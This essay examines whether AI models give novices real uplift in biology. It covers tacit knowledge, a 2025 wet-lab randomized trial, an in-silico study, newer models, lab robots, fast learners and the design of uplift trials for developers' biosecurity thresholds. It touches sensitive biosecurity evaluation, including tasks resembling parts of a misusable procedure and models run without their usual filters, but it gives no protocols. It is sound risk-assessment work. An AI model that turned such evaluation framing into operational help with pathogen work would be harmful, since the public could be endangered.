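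The sociologist Harry Collins showed in 1974 that tacit knowledge matters to experts too. He studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built the laser.

In later work, Collins distinguished several reasons why knowledge stays tacit. Sometimes nobody realizes that a newcomer needs to be told something, such as how short a certain wire has to be. An AI could supply such a detail if it is written down somewhere or the model can work it out. Balancing on a bicycle takes practice, however good the explanation. People also learn some things, such as which odd results to worry about, only by working among others in their field. AI advice should therefore help a lot with unspoken details but much less with skills that take physical practice.

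### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether this ability would help a beginner do the physical work, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the 2025 trial's organizers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the trial's results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and half came from fields related to biology. None had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours.

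The five tasks were measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resembled parts of a procedure that someone could misuse. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but no instructions. They had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

After 153 people took a four-hour course in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use both AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Neither group could ask another person for help.

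| Share who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three central tasks, too few to determine whether AI helped. The results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

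The evidence that AI helped people grow cells is somewhat stronger. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the full sample but reached it among people who attended regularly. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The most plausible reading is that AI helped modestly, and the results don't justify concluding that it made no difference.

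The results also don't fit the idea that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, skills people traditionally learn from a mentor. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, even though it depends more on choosing the right materials, which a model could in principle explain in writing. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

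Some of the AI's failures were therefore ordinary mistakes, which better models may not make. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so people may learn from demonstrations some of the skill that text leaves out. Participants also had frequent chances to test their work and try again, and such feedback usually helps people learn.

### Novices answering questions

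AI helped beginners much more on written and computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some answered difficult biology questions, while others, who could program, worked on longer design and coding problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

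Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so their scores don't show the best an expert can do.

The study was only partly randomized. Ten of the participants alternated between working with AI and without it, which controls for differences in ability but not for what they learned during the study. A ratio also doesn't show how accurate people were. An increase of about four times could mean that accuracy rose from 5 percent to 21 percent, or from 20 percent to 83 percent.

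Both studies mainly used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models is unlikely to explain the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) warns against comparing the two estimates directly, because the studies measured different things. But the gap fits the view that AI helps much more with knowing what to do than with doing it.

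In Zhang's study, AI models working alone often scored higher than beginners who used them. People sometimes failed to ask the right question or recognize the right answer. Something similar may have happened in the laboratory, where 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology could gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and notice bad answers. A developer that tested only complete beginners might therefore underestimate the uplift for the people its threshold describes.

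A developer can tighten safeguards because of written tests, long before anyone runs a laboratory trial. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 partly because of its tests of how much its models helped novices plan to acquire a biological weapon. Such tests had typically involved only eight to ten people. The same model was available in Hong's trial, which found no significant increase in completed work. That result doesn't make Anthropic's decision a mistake, since a developer that waits for proof that a model helps people with laboratory work may release a dangerous one in the meantime.

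### Why newer models could change the result

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025. Participants could use GPT-5 only from the seventh of the eight weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 from the last. Developers have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, among others. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models.

Such evidence can go out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 improved written answers about biological threats only slightly, and not significantly, compared with the internet alone. Zhang's participants, who used later models, improved about fourfold. The tests were different, so this is not a measured trend, but the GPT-4 result was not a good reason to feel reassured about o3.

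According to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues also describe, tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than Hong's trial suggests, because current models can give accurate guidance through a dangerous laboratory procedure. That is a good reason to strengthen safeguards, but it doesn't show that novices can carry out the guidance, since someone can receive perfect advice about a pipette and still measure badly. To find out how much the better advice helps novices, researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models and harmless tasks.

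### How realistic learning cuts both ways

Slow learning reduces the danger from text advice alone. A person needs several skills to complete a long procedure, and failure at any stage can ruin the result. Hong's participants had an easier job in some ways than someone working alone would. The researchers had built and stocked the laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and tested the participants' work for them. The participants never had to combine the tasks into one project.

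In other ways the trial made learning harder. Participants couldn't study the tasks at home, and they had at most 156 hours. Someone practising full time for a year would have about 2,000 hours, nearly 13 times as many. Extra time would help people without AI too, so it more clearly raises the overall risk from novices than the uplift from AI. AI might add more over a longer period if it kept people from giving up or repeating the same mistake, but an eight-week trial can't show this.

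Groups can also divide the work. One person with a job and a family might never master five techniques, but five people could learn one each. Chan and colleagues note that organized groups can pool skills and equipment, while people acting alone are limited by their own expertise. Google's reference to resources makes sense because someone with money can pay others for skills they will never learn themselves.

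Good individual guidance could speed up learning, although the evidence from education is mixed and comes from very different subjects. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes two experiments in which German university students learned to program. The estimated benefits of AI were 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations, but neither was statistically significant. The paper also describes a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, where pupils used Google's Gemini tutor in half their lessons for eight weeks. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations and that stronger students gained most.

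None of this shows that AI can teach a manual skill. An AI that watched someone work and corrected them as they went might teach better than one consulted through typed questions and photographs, as in 2025. Hong and colleagues suggest augmented reality, which displays guidance over a person's view of the bench, as one way to teach by demonstration.

Laboratory robots could make some of this learning unnecessary. According to Chan and colleagues, a robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. Another system looked after growing cells about as well as people did by hand. But people still do this work by hand in most laboratories, and *LabVLA* (2026), which trains robots for laboratory work, describes a substantial gap between its benchmark results and a system that scientists would trust with a real experiment.

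A threshold based on what novices can learn would miss an AI that no longer needed a novice to do the physical work. OpenAI's critical level covers this case, but only once a model can complete the whole process without a person. A robot that did only the hardest step could already make a large difference to someone who could do the rest.

### A few fast learners

Uplift trials usually report an average effect, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the label "uplift study" doesn't specify which effect the researchers are estimating. An employer who wants to know whether AI will help a typical trainee needs the average. The most capable users matter more for a threshold about catastrophic harm, because one success could be enough to cause it.

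Suppose 950 of 1,000 beginners have a 2 percent chance of completing a harmless test project, with or without AI. For the other 50, who learn unusually fast, AI raises the chance from 20 percent to 80 percent.

| | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 950 typical beginners | 19 | 19 |
| 50 fast learners | 10 | 40 |
| All 1,000 | 29 | 59 |

AI makes the fast learners four times as likely to succeed, but the overall success rate rises by only three percentage points, from 2.9 to 5.9 percent. In a trial with 77 people per group, that would mean about two successes without AI and four or five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

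Hong and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in the cell-growing task. In the internet group, people with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed, but they found no sign that AI helped such people more or less than others. Prior experience of biology or AI also made no clear difference to how much AI helped. With so few participants, these checks could have missed a large benefit to a small group. They also covered only the easiest of the three central tasks, because too few people completed the others.

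The number of people who try matters as well. If *N* people each have a chance *p* of success and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 50 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39 percent. If AI raises each person's chance to 2 percent, that figure rises to 64 percent, though 98 in every 100 people still fail. A typical novice's failure is therefore weak reassurance if many people are trying.

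If AI made people five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, the risk of an outbreak would not necessarily rise fivefold. Most people never try to make a weapon, and those who do may not be fast learners and would need more than skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made success five times as likely. In their judgement, this result was associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

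To learn more about fast learners, developers could give a large group a short, harmless laboratory task, select the people who improve fastest, and randomly assign them to work with or without AI for several months. This trial would also need fewer participants. A trial needs about 430 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in completion from 5 to 10 percent. If fast learners completed the work 30 percent of the time without AI, detecting an increase to 60 percent would take only about 40 per group. The result would not describe a typical novice, so developers should report it alongside the average and state how many hours of practice and what kind of guidance participants had.
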